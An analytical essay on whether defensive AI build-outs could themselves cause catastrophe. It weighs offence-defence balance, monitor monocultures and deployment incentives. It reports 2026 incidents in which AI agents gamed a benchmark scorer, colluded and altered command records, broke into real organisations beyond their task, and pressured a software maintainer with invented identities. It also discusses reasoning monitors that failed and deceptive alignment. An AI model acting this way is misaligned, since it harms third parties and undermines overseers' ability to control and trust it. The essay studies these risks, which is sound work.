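# How defensive AI systems could themselves cause a catastrophe

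## What a defensive AI build-out is, and why it might cause a catastrophe

A defensive AI build-out is the large-scale development and deployment of AI whose stated purpose is to prevent, detect or stop attacks and disasters. Some of it already exists. Banks use models to flag fraudulent payments, and email providers use similar ones to catch phishing. In July 2026 SecurityWeek described Cyber Shield, a British plan to use AI agents to defend the country's networks. Governments, AI companies and some safety researchers want to go much further and use AI to defend against engineered pandemics, military attack and hostile AI systems.

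The objection is that these defences could themselves cause a catastrophe. A defending AI is a system with a protective task and the access it needs to carry it out. Its aims might differ from its builders' aims. An outsider might take it over, or the government that runs it might use it to dominate everybody else, and the rush to build it might start an arms race. All of this could happen even if everyone involved sincerely wants protection.

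### Many routes, and the hope of blocking them together

People who worry about AI catastrophe usually have more than one scenario in mind. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) sorts the causes into malicious use (such as a terrorist with an AI-designed pathogen), competitive races that push states and companies to hand over control too early, accidents inside organisations, and rogue AIs that humans cannot control. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit, lists loss of control, misuse, war between great powers and a lasting authoritarian regime. On either list, preventing one kind of catastrophe leaves the others possible, so a world that has ruled out AI takeover can still lose a billion people to an engineered virus. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) concludes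 that governments should try to avoid catastrophic risks of any kind, rather than rely entirely on technical progress against one of them.

Fixing the problem at its source is difficult because making one company's models safe does nothing about the models that others train. Defence looks attractive because a good defence works whoever the attacker is. Cleaning indoor air removes a virus regardless of who made it, and a power grid without software flaws resists a criminal, a foreign army, or a runaway AI.

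*You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1*, a blog post from The Course Correct, is largely critical of this hope but states it well. Society usually makes a technology safe by releasing early versions and learning from what goes wrong, which is a terrible way to learn about pandemics or superintelligent agents. Forecasting is hard too. The sensible course is therefore to speed up whatever favours defenders. By the time dangerous capabilities mature, an attack would be expensive and likely to fail, and some would-be attackers would never try. The best-known version of the idea is defensive accelerationism, or d/acc, the programme of Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum.

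### Why build it at all

The case for AI defences starts from the observation that attackers will have AI whatever defenders do. *To defend against malicious AI* (Nouri, 2025) reviews the alternatives to such defences. Export controls on chips slow rivals down, but Huawei makes up for weaker chips by wiring together large numbers of them. Company safeguards help, but during testing Anthropic's Opus 4 model still produced detailed instructions for acquiring dangerous viruses and broke into several computers on its own. Models of comparable power circulate freely and nobody can recall them, so defenders who decline to use AI would give up a tool that attackers still have.

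The other half of the case is that human defenders are too slow. Business Standard's *AI-powered cyberattacks are rising* reports figures from the security company CrowdStrike on how long intruders take to move from the first machine they enter to the next. The average fell from 98 minutes in 2021 to 29 minutes in 2025, and the fastest case took 27 seconds, which is quicker than any on-call engineer responds. Another company, Qualys, found that attackers had begun exploiting 46 of 52 software flaws before organisations finished installing the fixes. Both companies sell security products, so the exact numbers deserve some suspicion, but the British government has drawn the same conclusion. The UK Government's *Security Minister's speech to CYBERUK 2026* (2026) states that "we cannot fight a machine-speed threat with human-speed bureaucracy". In an accompanying announcement, the government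 asks AI companies to help build systems that find and fix flaws in critical networks autonomously.

Defenders also have one advantage in that they can go first. Once the owner finds and fixes a flaw, no future attacker can use it. The fullest survey of the evidence on this is the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. It describes a competition in which one AI system found, on its own, 77% of the vulnerabilities that the organisers had planted in real software. It also cites Google's Big Sleep agent, which reportedly foiled an attempt to exploit a flaw in 2025. Anyone who objects to defensive AI has to propose another way to deal with attackers.

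### Misalignment, dual use and the offence-defence balance

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers and operators did not intend. This can happen without malice. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), the system may work exactly as programmed and still pursue goals that conflict with what people wanted. For example, an intrusion-response agent trained to minimise recorded breaches could do well on that measure by disconnecting a hospital from the network or by deleting the breach records.

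*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) separates misuse from misalignment by whether the human or the AI has the bad intent, and defines misuse as a user causing harm against the developer's intent. This definition doesn't cover a government that builds a defensive monitoring system and turns it on its own citizens, because the government is the developer. It is therefore clearer to divide what can go wrong into misalignment, abuse by the operators, and hijacking, in which an outsider causes the defending AI to act against the people it serves.

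A tool or finding is dual-use if it can serve both protection and attack. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (Corsi, Kilian and Mallah, 2024) gives the example of pattern recognition, which can detect anomalies in a network or help an attack avoid detection. A program that searches for software flaws is a clearer example, because the list of flaws it produces is as useful to an attacker as to the software's owner.

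The offence-defence balance is how hard it is to attack successfully compared with how hard it is to prevent the attack. The Course Correct expresses it as a ratio x:y, where x is the cost of an attack and y is the cost of stopping it, so 3:1 favours the defender and 1:2 favours the attacker. The ratio is specific to one attacker, one defender and one objective. In the post's invented example, an invader who wants half of a mountainous country faces a ratio of 3:1, but one who wants all of it faces 1:1, because the small population has to spread out to defend the whole country.

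When either side might strike first, there are two ratios, one for each direction, and the post multiplies them. If a country faces 3:1 when it attacks its rival and 1:6 when the rival attacks, the combined balance is 1:2, which favours attack for both. Improving one ratio can also worsen another, so "more defence" is not a single quantity that only goes up. In a contrived example, the invented country builds impenetrable walls, which allow a different neighbour to release biological weapons it had never dared to use for fear that the disease would spread home.

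Nobody knows whether AI favours attackers or defenders overall. Bengio and colleagues call the question uncertain for cyberattacks. They say the same skills help both sides find flaws, but operators of critical systems need assurance that an AI tool is reliable, and there is no standard method for providing it. Attackers don't need that assurance. In biology, they cite a study suggesting that offence already has the advantage and that AI may increase it. They also warn that AI research meant to make society more resilient may speed up offence, and that systems that help governments interpret large data streams could be used for surveillance and social control.

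Their evidence stops at December 2025, when nobody had reported an AI system carrying out a complete cyberattack in the real world. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. The article mainly covers a warning by Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders can. But Martin also reports that software makers had issued fixes at record rates since June, while no comparable rise in attacks had appeared.

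### What could a hostile controller do with it?

Passive defence protects people without finding or acting against an adversary. An air filter, for example, can remove a virus from the air even if no laboratory has identified it. In active defence, a system watches for threats, decides what counts as one and acts against it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes the reactive form as a chain from dangerous behaviour to detection, then containment, then intervention. It adds that preventive restrictions can block an action without detecting each instance of it.

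A simple way to sort defences by how much they could contribute to a catastrophe is to ask what is the most harm each could cause if whoever or whatever controls it turned hostile tomorrow.

| Defence | Worst use by a hostile controller | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Air filters in buildings | Switch them off, so that occupants lose the protection | Passive |
| Verified software, with a mathematical proof that it lacks a class of faults | Very little once it is running; a dishonest author could hide a fault that the proof does not cover | Passive |
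| Automatic patching | Send malicious code to every machine that accepts the updates | Passive result, active delivery |
| Population monitoring | Find and follow opponents, and blackmail or arrest them | Active |
| Autonomous counter-attack | Attack anyone within reach, including the people it protects | Active |

The harm grows down the table as one controller can affect more machines or people and do more to each. The AI's sophistication matters less than one might think, since an air filter designed by a brilliant AI would still only filter air.

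Patching is the row that people are most likely to misjudge. A repaired program is a passive defence, but the system that delivers repairs has standing permission to rewrite other people's computers, which is roughly the access an attacker spends months trying to get. By contrast, Bengio and colleagues mention a programme run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, to translate old C code into Rust and so eliminate a large family of memory faults. If an AI does the translating, people can check the new code before anybody runs it, and no AI has to stay in the system afterwards. The objection therefore applies fully only to AI that stays in the system and keeps its access.

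Not every active system is dangerous, either. A card-fraud model watches, decides and acts, but a hostile controller could at worst use it to block honest payments and approve stolen ones. The defensive models Nouri proposes would have more reach, because they would sit inside the control systems of power grids and inside DNA synthesis lines, and would respond "before humans even know something is wrong". He accepts that systems so deep in critical infrastructure need hardening against tampering.

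The defences in the top two rows don't cover enough kinds of attack. Clean air does not prevent a coup, and a proof about software does not stop an employee from handing over a password. Anyone hoping to block most of the routes at once therefore has a reason to build systems that can recognise an attack nobody foresaw.

### The argument in four premises

The objection, in its strongest form, runs as follows.

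1. Stopping highly capable attackers needs a defending AI with comparable skill, wide access and a speed beyond human review.
2. Such a system can turn against the people it protects, through its own aims, through outsiders who hijack it or through its operators.
3. Its skill and access would then suffice for a catastrophe.
4. Fear and competition will put it in place before anyone can rule this out.

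If all four premises hold, a build-out meant to prevent catastrophe could plausibly cause one. Much of the argument's strength comes from the support premise 1 gives to premise 3. The defender could use any capability it needs to defeat a serious attacker against its owners too, so a defender too weak to threaten them would also be too weak to protect them from such an attacker.

Byrnes (2022) supports premise 1, that defence needs a powerful defender. He argued in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* that ordinary measures such as better cybersecurity seem unlikely to be enough. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.) He thought that even powerful, well-behaved AGIs might fail to stop bad ones, partly because humans would not trust them with enough freedom to act, and that success might take extreme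 measures, including friendly AGIs that humans could no longer correct. If he is right, a weak defender is useless, but a strong one may also lose, in which case its owners will have taken on its dangers for little protection.

There is also evidence against premise 1. The Straits Times' *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks* reports tests in which the security firm Horizon3 planted fake files, such as false log-in details, for AI hackers to find. The 21 models tested fell for them 78.5% of the time, compared with 37% for human hackers, even though a fake password file has no skill of its own. In a separate study by the firm Ensign InfoSecurity, ten frontier models all broke into a test system, but at least half then struggled to steal log-in details and move between machines consistently. The head of Horizon3, who has a commercial interest in praising decoys,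 concedes that a capable attacker may recognise them. The results are therefore evidence against premise 1 for the attackers of 2026, but weaker evidence about the highly capable attackers that the premise concerns.

Premise 2, that the defender can turn, is only a claim about what is possible, and it is hard to deny. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, notes that AI systems can misbehave badly with no adversary present, and that attackers can construct inputs that produce the results they want. Bengio and colleagues list several ways to compromise a system, from corrupting the information it relies on to tampering with its development to give it a hidden objective. Researchers have trained models to pursue simple hidden objectives, but nobody has established that tampering would work in practice, and some experts expect ordinary security to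 prevent it. It remains unclear how likely any of this is in a carefully built system, and the four premises alone don't settle it.

Premise 3 is that the system's skill and access would be enough to cause a catastrophe. Whether this is true depends on the type of defence. It is false for air filters, arguable for patching, and almost true by definition for a system that launches counter-attacks across a continent. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that accidents in automated warfare could escalate before humans could intervene, so a catastrophe would not require any system to turn hostile. The usual reply is to divide access among many smaller systems, so that no single one has enough to cause a catastrophe.

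Premise 4, about fear and competition, is a claim about institutions. *The AI Risk Spectrum* describes how racing creates pressure to deploy systems before adequate safety testing. States also face the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less safe, so they arm too. But premise 4 is easy to overstate. A hospital that refuses to install an agent until somebody can vouch for it is a small counterexample. Chismon complained that defenders are deploying AI too slowly, and Bengio and colleagues report the same hesitation where reliability is essential. Nouri, an enthusiast, wants rigorous testing before wide adoption.

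### A new route is not the same as a higher total

Even if defensive AI does open a new route to catastrophe, building it could still be the right choice. Fire engines sometimes kill pedestrians, but cities are still safer with them than without them.

Some arithmetic helps, with numbers that are purely illustrative and estimate nothing. Take five independent routes: engineered disease, cyberattack, AI takeover, seizure of power by people, and war between great powers. Give each a 2% chance of producing a catastrophe over some period. The chance of at least one is

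1 − (0.98)⁵ ≈ 9.6%.

Now add a defence that halves each risk to 1%. The total falls to

1 − (0.99)⁵ ≈ 4.9%.

If the defence itself causes a catastrophe with probability d, the total probability becomes 1 − (1 − d)(0.99)⁵. This equals the original 9.6% when d is about 5%, so the defence makes the world safer only if d is below that. At d = 1%, the total is 5.9%, much lower than the original, so in this example a 1% chance that the defence causes a catastrophe is not enough reason to reject it.

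The break-even point depends on the assumptions. A defence that cuts each risk by a quarter lowers the total only if its own risk is below about 2.5%, while for one that cuts each by nine tenths the limit is 8.7%. The break-even point also depends on the alternative, and a powerful defence looks better when compared with no defence than with passive measures. If passive measures alone would cut each risk by a quarter and add no risk of their own, the total would be 7.3%. The more powerful defence, which halves each risk, would then be worth choosing only if its own risk were below about 2.5%.

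A higher background risk also raises the tolerable level of d, the chance that the defence itself causes a catastrophe. At 10% per route the total risk is 41%, and a defence that halves the risk from each route would break even with d at almost 24%. Whether pessimists should therefore accept a more dangerous defence depends on why they are pessimistic. Barnett and Scher regard loss of control as the default outcome of building superintelligent AI in the near term. If they are right, it is also the default outcome for a superintelligent defensive AI, so d rises along with the risk the defence was meant to reduce. Someone who mainly fears terrorists with pathogens can consistently think the background risk is high and d is low. Two people who agree on the 41% could therefore disagree about whether to build the defence.

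The sums also treat all catastrophes as equally bad, which they are not, and assume the routes are independent. *Against racing to AGI* raises the possibility that some routes are negatively correlated, since learning that AI takeover is unrealistic may make catastrophic misuse more likely.

### When one defence covers every route

Defences are least independent when one system provides all of them. If network security, disease surveillance and military warning were built separately and are run by different people, a flaw in one is little evidence of a flaw in the others, but if all three run on copies of one AI model, a single flaw may make them all vulnerable.

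*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) calls the result a "defensive monoculture". In its mathematical model, AI monitors that share a foundation model (the large general model from which developers build specialised ones) also share a blind direction, a kind of event that all of them tend to miss. The paper is about finance and its results depend on its modelling assumptions, but the mechanism is general. If two monitors each miss one attack in ten and their errors are independent, both miss the same attack one time in a hundred. If they always miss the same attacks, both fail one time in ten, and the second monitor catches nothing that the first misses.

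Adding more copies of a monitor helps little when their errors are correlated. By a standard result in statistics, averaging N monitors whose errors have correlation r is as accurate as averaging N / (1 + (N − 1)r) independent ones. With r = 0.2, a hundred monitors are about as accurate as five independent ones, and adding more cannot raise that number above five.

Correlation alone barely changes the chance of at least one catastrophe. If one shared defence covered all five routes, with a 50% chance of stopping everything and a 50% chance of stopping nothing, the chance of at least one would be 4.8%, practically the same as before. The chance of two or more would roughly double, but only from about 0.1% to 0.2%.

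The calculation ignores that attackers choose when to strike. The 2% figures assume attackers who mostly do not know whether the defence will hold, but an intruder who has found the common flaw knows it will fail and can use every route while the owners believe they are protected. The owners may also have let their older protections lapse. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) describes a related problem in AI safety research, where some alignment work might create a false sense of security and lead people to skip precautions they would otherwise have taken. A hospital that trusts its AI defender could similarly stop rehearsing how to work from paper records. If the defending AI turns on its owners, they lose their protection just as they gain a new attacker, so treating d as one more independent risk overstates how much the defence helps.

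The obvious remedy is to use a variety of defences. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends diversity and redundancy in cyber defence, including tools that use no machine learning, because machine learning "will never be foolproof". *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* similarly recommends building monitors on different foundations instead of adding more copies of the same one. It also favours using AI for prevention, such as finding and removing weaknesses in advance, because in its model better detection and response help with common, reversible incidents but not with rare, irreversible ones.

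However, using five different defenders also gives attackers more systems to hijack. If each has an independent 1% chance of turning against the people it protects, the chance that at least one does is 4.9%. Variety is worth this added risk only if none of the five has enough access to cause a catastrophe by itself.

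## When the defending AI has aims of its own

A defending AI could turn on the people it protects because an outsider hijacked it or because its operators abused it. It could also do so because of what it learned in training, even if everyone around it acted in good faith. Until the summer of 2026, people argued about this kind of misalignment almost entirely from theory. That summer, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own using software tools) broke into real organisations while testers were measuring their hacking skills. The incidents are messy evidence, but they bear directly on what a defending AI might do.

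### What protective work supplies

To black out a region through its electricity company, an attacker has to get into the company's network and find its weaknesses without the staff noticing, then do the damage before anyone reacts. An AI that defends the same network already has most of what the attacker needs.

A defending AI would probably have administrative control of the systems it protects from its first day, since it could not install fixes or shut out intruders without it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much time and computing an AI without that control would need to gain it. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy and gave models a connection to it but no log-in for the company's systems. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took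 a median of 15.4 hours and $168 of computing to gain administrative control of the research systems.

The defender also learns the network's weaknesses, because finding them is its job. At any moment it holds a list of the flaws that nobody has fixed yet. If it has read the emergency plans, it also knows which backups work and what the staff will do when the lights go out. A misaligned defender could leave one flaw off the list it gives the engineers. (On a larger scale, AI systems might withhold whole defensive technologies.)

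To keep up with attackers, operators also let the defender disconnect machines or rewrite code without waiting for approval. The same permission lets it take harmful actions, at least until somebody objects. In a crisis people may take a long time to object, because they expect drastic measures.

The last advantage is that the defender can influence what the company's staff are told, because they learn about attacks largely from it. If it reports an intruder in the substations and recommends disconnecting them, a manager with five minutes to decide will probably agree. Afterwards, the defender's own logs are the main record of whether there was an intruder.

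Human security staff have all of this too, and companies cope by dividing duties, checking backgrounds and prosecuting offenders. But a corrupt administrator is one person at one company, whereas hundreds of companies could run copies of the same flawed model. Engineers can, however, put a model back into the same situation a thousand times and read its reasoning each time, which they can't do with an administrator.

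Even an AI that doesn't want power could misuse the same position, for example if it was trained only to keep the number of recorded breaches low.

### What agents did in the summer of 2026

The largest incident began in the second week of July, when OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym. In this benchmark, each agent has to exploit a known software flaw and retrieve a hidden string as proof. The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

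OpenAI intended each agent to work alone. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents stuck on them looked for other ways to pass. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. They put most of their effort into fooling the automatic scorer. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments, and some agents gave up their own chance of passing so that others could learn how the scorer behaved.

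On 11 July the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, mainly to learn more about the scorer. About 700 of them took part. They recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but they joined because they expected the group's research to be useful and because of what METR calls a general inclination to help their "peers".

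The attack was also unnecessary. Greenblatt (2026) says in his own summary of the work, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that the agents had a way to produce the right answer for any task within four hours. They kept going because they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the answer. OpenAI had never set up that check, so the agents could have handed the answers in.

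The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and looked at almost nothing outside 7–13 July. They could not run the internal model behind most of the activity, and they had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could redact the report, although METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the text notes it.

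On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during security tests, and it later found a fourth case from January. In every case the instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, copying user data in bulk and deleting records. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library. Fifteen systems installed it, and Mythos 5 used log-in details from one of them to enter a security company's database.

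Anthropic first said that the models had mistaken the real internet for part of the exercise, which made the incidents look more like operational failures than misalignment. It withdrew that explanation in September, after its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from various points in the incident and varied the evidence it saw. Stronger signs that the targets were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now describes the faults as biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and recklessness in pursuit of the task.

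An internal research model did better in the original episode, stopping as soon as it recognised that its target was real. But when the researchers repeated the episode, the model kept attacking in most reruns, so the good outcome may have been luck.

AISI also had trouble that same week. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve two simulated networks. In ten of the runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations, and AISI counted 19 such actions. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

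The worst case was an attempted supply-chain attack, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that other people will install. The agent used several invented identities to pressure the maintainer of a public software project into accepting its code. The maintainer refused. AISI found no real-world harm, but thought that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. Errors in some prompts also made the task look impossible within the rules. Those errors can't be the whole explanation, because agents also overstepped in some runs where they had everything they needed. OpenAI points out that nobody had told the agents what they could and could not do on the open internet. By October AISI was describing its own incident as one of "alignment failures".

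AISI later ran a fully simulated test, again with the filters off, in which no action could reach a live system. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack on out-of-scope software in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for the older GPT-5.5. Astra still occasionally completed such an attack after AISI rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed local systems were in scope. It often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

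OpenAI's own tests suggest the opposite. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a blog post from a security company, quotes OpenAI's finding that Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. OpenAI also reports that Astra is much less likely than Sol to take destructive actions in realistic office work. The tests differ, so both sets of results could be right, but nobody can yet rank two models by how well they keep to their instructions without specifying the instructions and the setting.

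### From test agents to defenders

These agents have roughly the skills a strong cyber defender needs. According to Help Net Security, the models in Zero Energy formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools. A defender looking for undiscovered flaws would do much the same.

Many of the agents overstepped when they could see no permitted way to finish the task. A defender that is losing to an intruder and has run out of permitted responses is in a similar position. If the attack is coming through another company's servers, for instance, a reckless defender might break into those servers to stop it.

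This behaviour may not carry over to defensive systems, because the testers had told the agents to attack something, whereas a defender is told to protect. Anthropic also considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, and found that the filters it ships with one of its released models would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. These findings are less reassuring for defence than for office work, because a defender that probes its own network for weaknesses does many of the things that such filters are meant to block. Its operators would probably want them loosened.

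The agents' aims were also narrow. Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned exercise, no coordination between agents and no attempt to evade oversight. The OpenAI agents did coordinate, and in about 7% of the transcripts METR examined, they had made the record show a different command from the one that ran. But these were small trials of a method for fooling the scorer, which is very different from planning to seize a country, and Greenblatt reports that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. METR did not examine whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, because its agreement with OpenAI excluded that question.

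Premise 2 therefore has decent support if it means that AI systems pursue tasks recklessly, but very little if it means that they have concealed long-term plans. Models from two leading companies have recklessly pursued a task in ways that harmed other people, and none of these cases revealed such a plan. Recklessness could be enough to cause a catastrophe if the system had sufficient access. For example, a defender could black out a region to keep an intruder away from the controls, without having any secret ambition. But the damage in 2026 was far from catastrophic, and people were able to stop it.

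### Good conduct on quiet days

A defender's record on routine alerts doesn't show how often it would fail in a real emergency, though operators will naturally judge it by that record. If it has handled 10,000 independent routine alerts without a serious failure, they can be 95% confident that its failure rate on such alerts is below about 0.03% (roughly 3 divided by the number of trials). But if there has never been a real emergency, they have no trials of that kind. Realistic drills would help a little. After ten drills without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is still 26%, because a system that fails 26% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing all ten.

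A low average rate of incidents can leave an operator unprepared for a much higher rate in a particular setting. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and found four incidents, which comprised seven runs, or about one run in 69 million. In AISI's test, Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of 43 runs. These figures don't estimate the same rate, because the two organisations counted different things and most of Anthropic's transcripts came from work in which nothing like this could have happened.

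Emergencies also differ from routine work in ways that seem to matter. The evidence is more confusing, the stakes are higher, and people may give the system more freedom just when they have less time to watch it. Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed misalignment this severe, and they had never included a security exercise with no permitted solution and conflicting signs about whether it was a simulation. Anthropic has since added one, but the next emergency may be unusual in some other way.

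A worse possibility is deceptive alignment, in which a misaligned system deliberately behaves well in training so that its developer will deploy it. A clean record would then be no evidence of safety, because safe and unsafe systems would both produce one. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* treated this as hypothetical in 2023 because the systems of the time seemed incapable of such elaborate deception. The incidents of 2026 are not examples of deceptive alignment, but they weaken the case for dismissing it on those grounds.

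Developers could get better evidence by staging emergencies, but a model may notice that an emergency is staged. AISI regards this as the main limitation of its Astra test. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident, its newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Nobody knows whether they would have behaved better in a real incident. A model can also mistake a real situation for a simulation, as Mythos 5 did with the internet. A defender that mistook a real emergency for a drill could do real damage. In a September revision to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

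### The dangerous valley

*Safeguarding the Safeguards* explains why partial progress on alignment might not make things safer. A developer will not deploy a system that is obviously likely to cause a disaster, because the developer would suffer too. A very well aligned system is mostly safe to deploy. The paper calls the range in between a dangerous valley, where a system is safe enough for deployment to benefit the developer but not safe enough for it to benefit society.

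As an invented example, suppose a developer would earn $1 billion from a defending AI and could lose only the $10 billion it has if the AI caused a disaster. Deployment is worthwhile for the developer if the chance of disaster is below 10%. Society would gain $5 billion from the system but lose $1 trillion in a disaster, so deployment is worthwhile for society only if the chance is below 0.5%. The valley is the range between 0.5% and 10%, where deployment is worthwhile for the developer but not for society.

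Suppose p starts at 20%. The developer keeps the system in the laboratory and nothing happens. Alignment researchers then cut p to 5%, and the developer deploys it. Society now faces an expected loss of $45 billion (5 − 0.05 × 1,000 = −45). If the researchers had cut p to 0.1%, society's expected gain would have been $4 billion.

The valley can be narrower or wider when the system is used for defence. If going without the system would mean another $50 billion in expected losses from attacks, society should accept a p of up to 5.5%, which makes the valley much narrower. But frightened customers also pay more, and if the developer's earnings doubled, it would deploy at any p below 20%. The size of the valley therefore depends on whether the outside threat is as bad as customers fear. If they exaggerate it, the developer has more incentive to deploy without any added benefit to society.

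In practice nobody knows p, so a developer can enter the valley by accident. In one of Anthropic's recreated exercises, Mythos 5 was willing to commit a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 engaged in such behaviour about 30% of the time. That is a big improvement, but a 30% rate should still disqualify them from running a power grid unsupervised. Buyers would find a later model that scored 1% much more tempting, even though 1% could still be too high.

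*Safeguarding the Safeguards* suggests licensing, so that a regulator who cares about society's losses makes the decision. It also warns that the problem applies to anyone who influences deployment, including regulators. A government that expects a foreign attack could be as impatient as the company.

### Can a good AI stop a bad one?

Supporters of AI defence reply that good AIs should outnumber and outperform bad ones, because most large developers and governments want AI that behaves well and have far more computing power than criminals do. The good AIs could detect the bad ones and shut them down. On this argument, not every AI in the world has to be safe.

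Using AI defenders requires them to be reliably aligned, including in a crisis and when the attacker is another AI. In the Hugging Face incident, METR identified 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, and over 90% of them quickly joined in. OpenAI had not asked any of them to act as guards, so the incident didn't test how guards would behave, but it is a bad sign for a plan in which copies of a model police one another. The investigators also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts, although that model had been responsible for roughly 5% of the activity.

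The defenders also have to stay ahead of the attackers. AISI found in 2026 that leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were four to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking skills. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. A defender with the newest closed model is therefore several months ahead of an attacker who relies on downloads, but has no lead over one who has stolen the same model.

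The Zero Energy test network shows how quickly a defence can go out of date. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building the network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra in every attempt it finished. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the July incidents, never succeeded.

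But Zero Energy had only automatic protection on its machines, with no security team and no AI that responded to intrusions. AISI had also turned off some Windows protections, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had planned. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result does not show that a model could evade a capable security team. Even the fastest run took over five hours, which is a long time to go unnoticed on a monitored network. So a defender that is alert and knows its own network might not need to be cleverer than the attacker. A five-hour break-in also leaves time for people to take part in the response, which weakens premise 1.

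The two requirements, reliable alignment and a lead over attackers, conflict because a defender has to use the newest model to stay ahead, and testers have had the least time to study that model. If the lead is four to seven months and thorough testing takes three, the useful lead is one to four months. Testing may take longer than that, since METR's agreement to investigate just Anthropic's four incidents runs for an initial eight weeks. Operators also can't assume that newer models are safer. Anthropic's newer models did better than Mythos 5 in the company's recreated tests, but GPT-6 Astra did worse than its predecessors in AISI's tests.

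If the defender turns out to be misaligned, its lead over attackers is probably also a lead over whoever tries to shut it down.

### Better training, narrower tools and more systems

Better alignment training is the most direct remedy, and there is some evidence that it works. Anthropic found that adding more alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning on a test it had kept out of training. However, it could not find a single root cause of Mythos 5's behaviour, so it is hard to be sure that the cause is gone. Help Net Security reports that AISI considers past incidents a valuable guide to what to test for, and regards spotting entirely new kinds of failure as an urgent open problem. A defender would rarely face a real emergency, so its worst failure could easily be of a new kind. Training that only partly succeeds also risks the dangerous valley.

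Another reply is that defenders don't need such broad abilities. A program that only proposes fixes to an engineer would be poorly suited to causing a catastrophe, but like the passive defences, it would leave many kinds of attack uncovered. The models that broke into Zero Energy were general-purpose, which suggests that the strongest security skills currently come with many other abilities.

Developers could instead take a general model and restrict what it can reach, but the OpenAI agents got around restrictions of this kind. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) cites researchers who say that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. But Anthropic believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented its own incidents. Even if Anthropic is right, isolation is of limited use for a defensive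 AI, which needs access to the network it protects.

Using several independent systems, so that one can catch another's mistakes, is probably the most promising of these ideas. Different models seem to fail at different rates. In AISI's runs, Mythos 5 overstepped about 21% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol about 3%, although with so few runs the true gap could be much smaller or larger. But separate systems stay independent only if they can't influence one another. One agent in AISI's test left public offers of help for other agents, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. Anthropic also tried a monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the event. It would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that everything was simulated.

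Anthropic's monitors that block actions as they happen caught these behaviours reliably, so operators would do well not to rely on a monitor that accepts the defender's account of itself. They could also have a person review the defender's work. In AISI's most serious case, the check that worked was a software maintainer who read the code and rejected it. Requiring such a review before every major action would make a defender considerably safer, but it would sacrifice some of the speed that was the main reason for using AI.

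## AI cyber defence on a national scale

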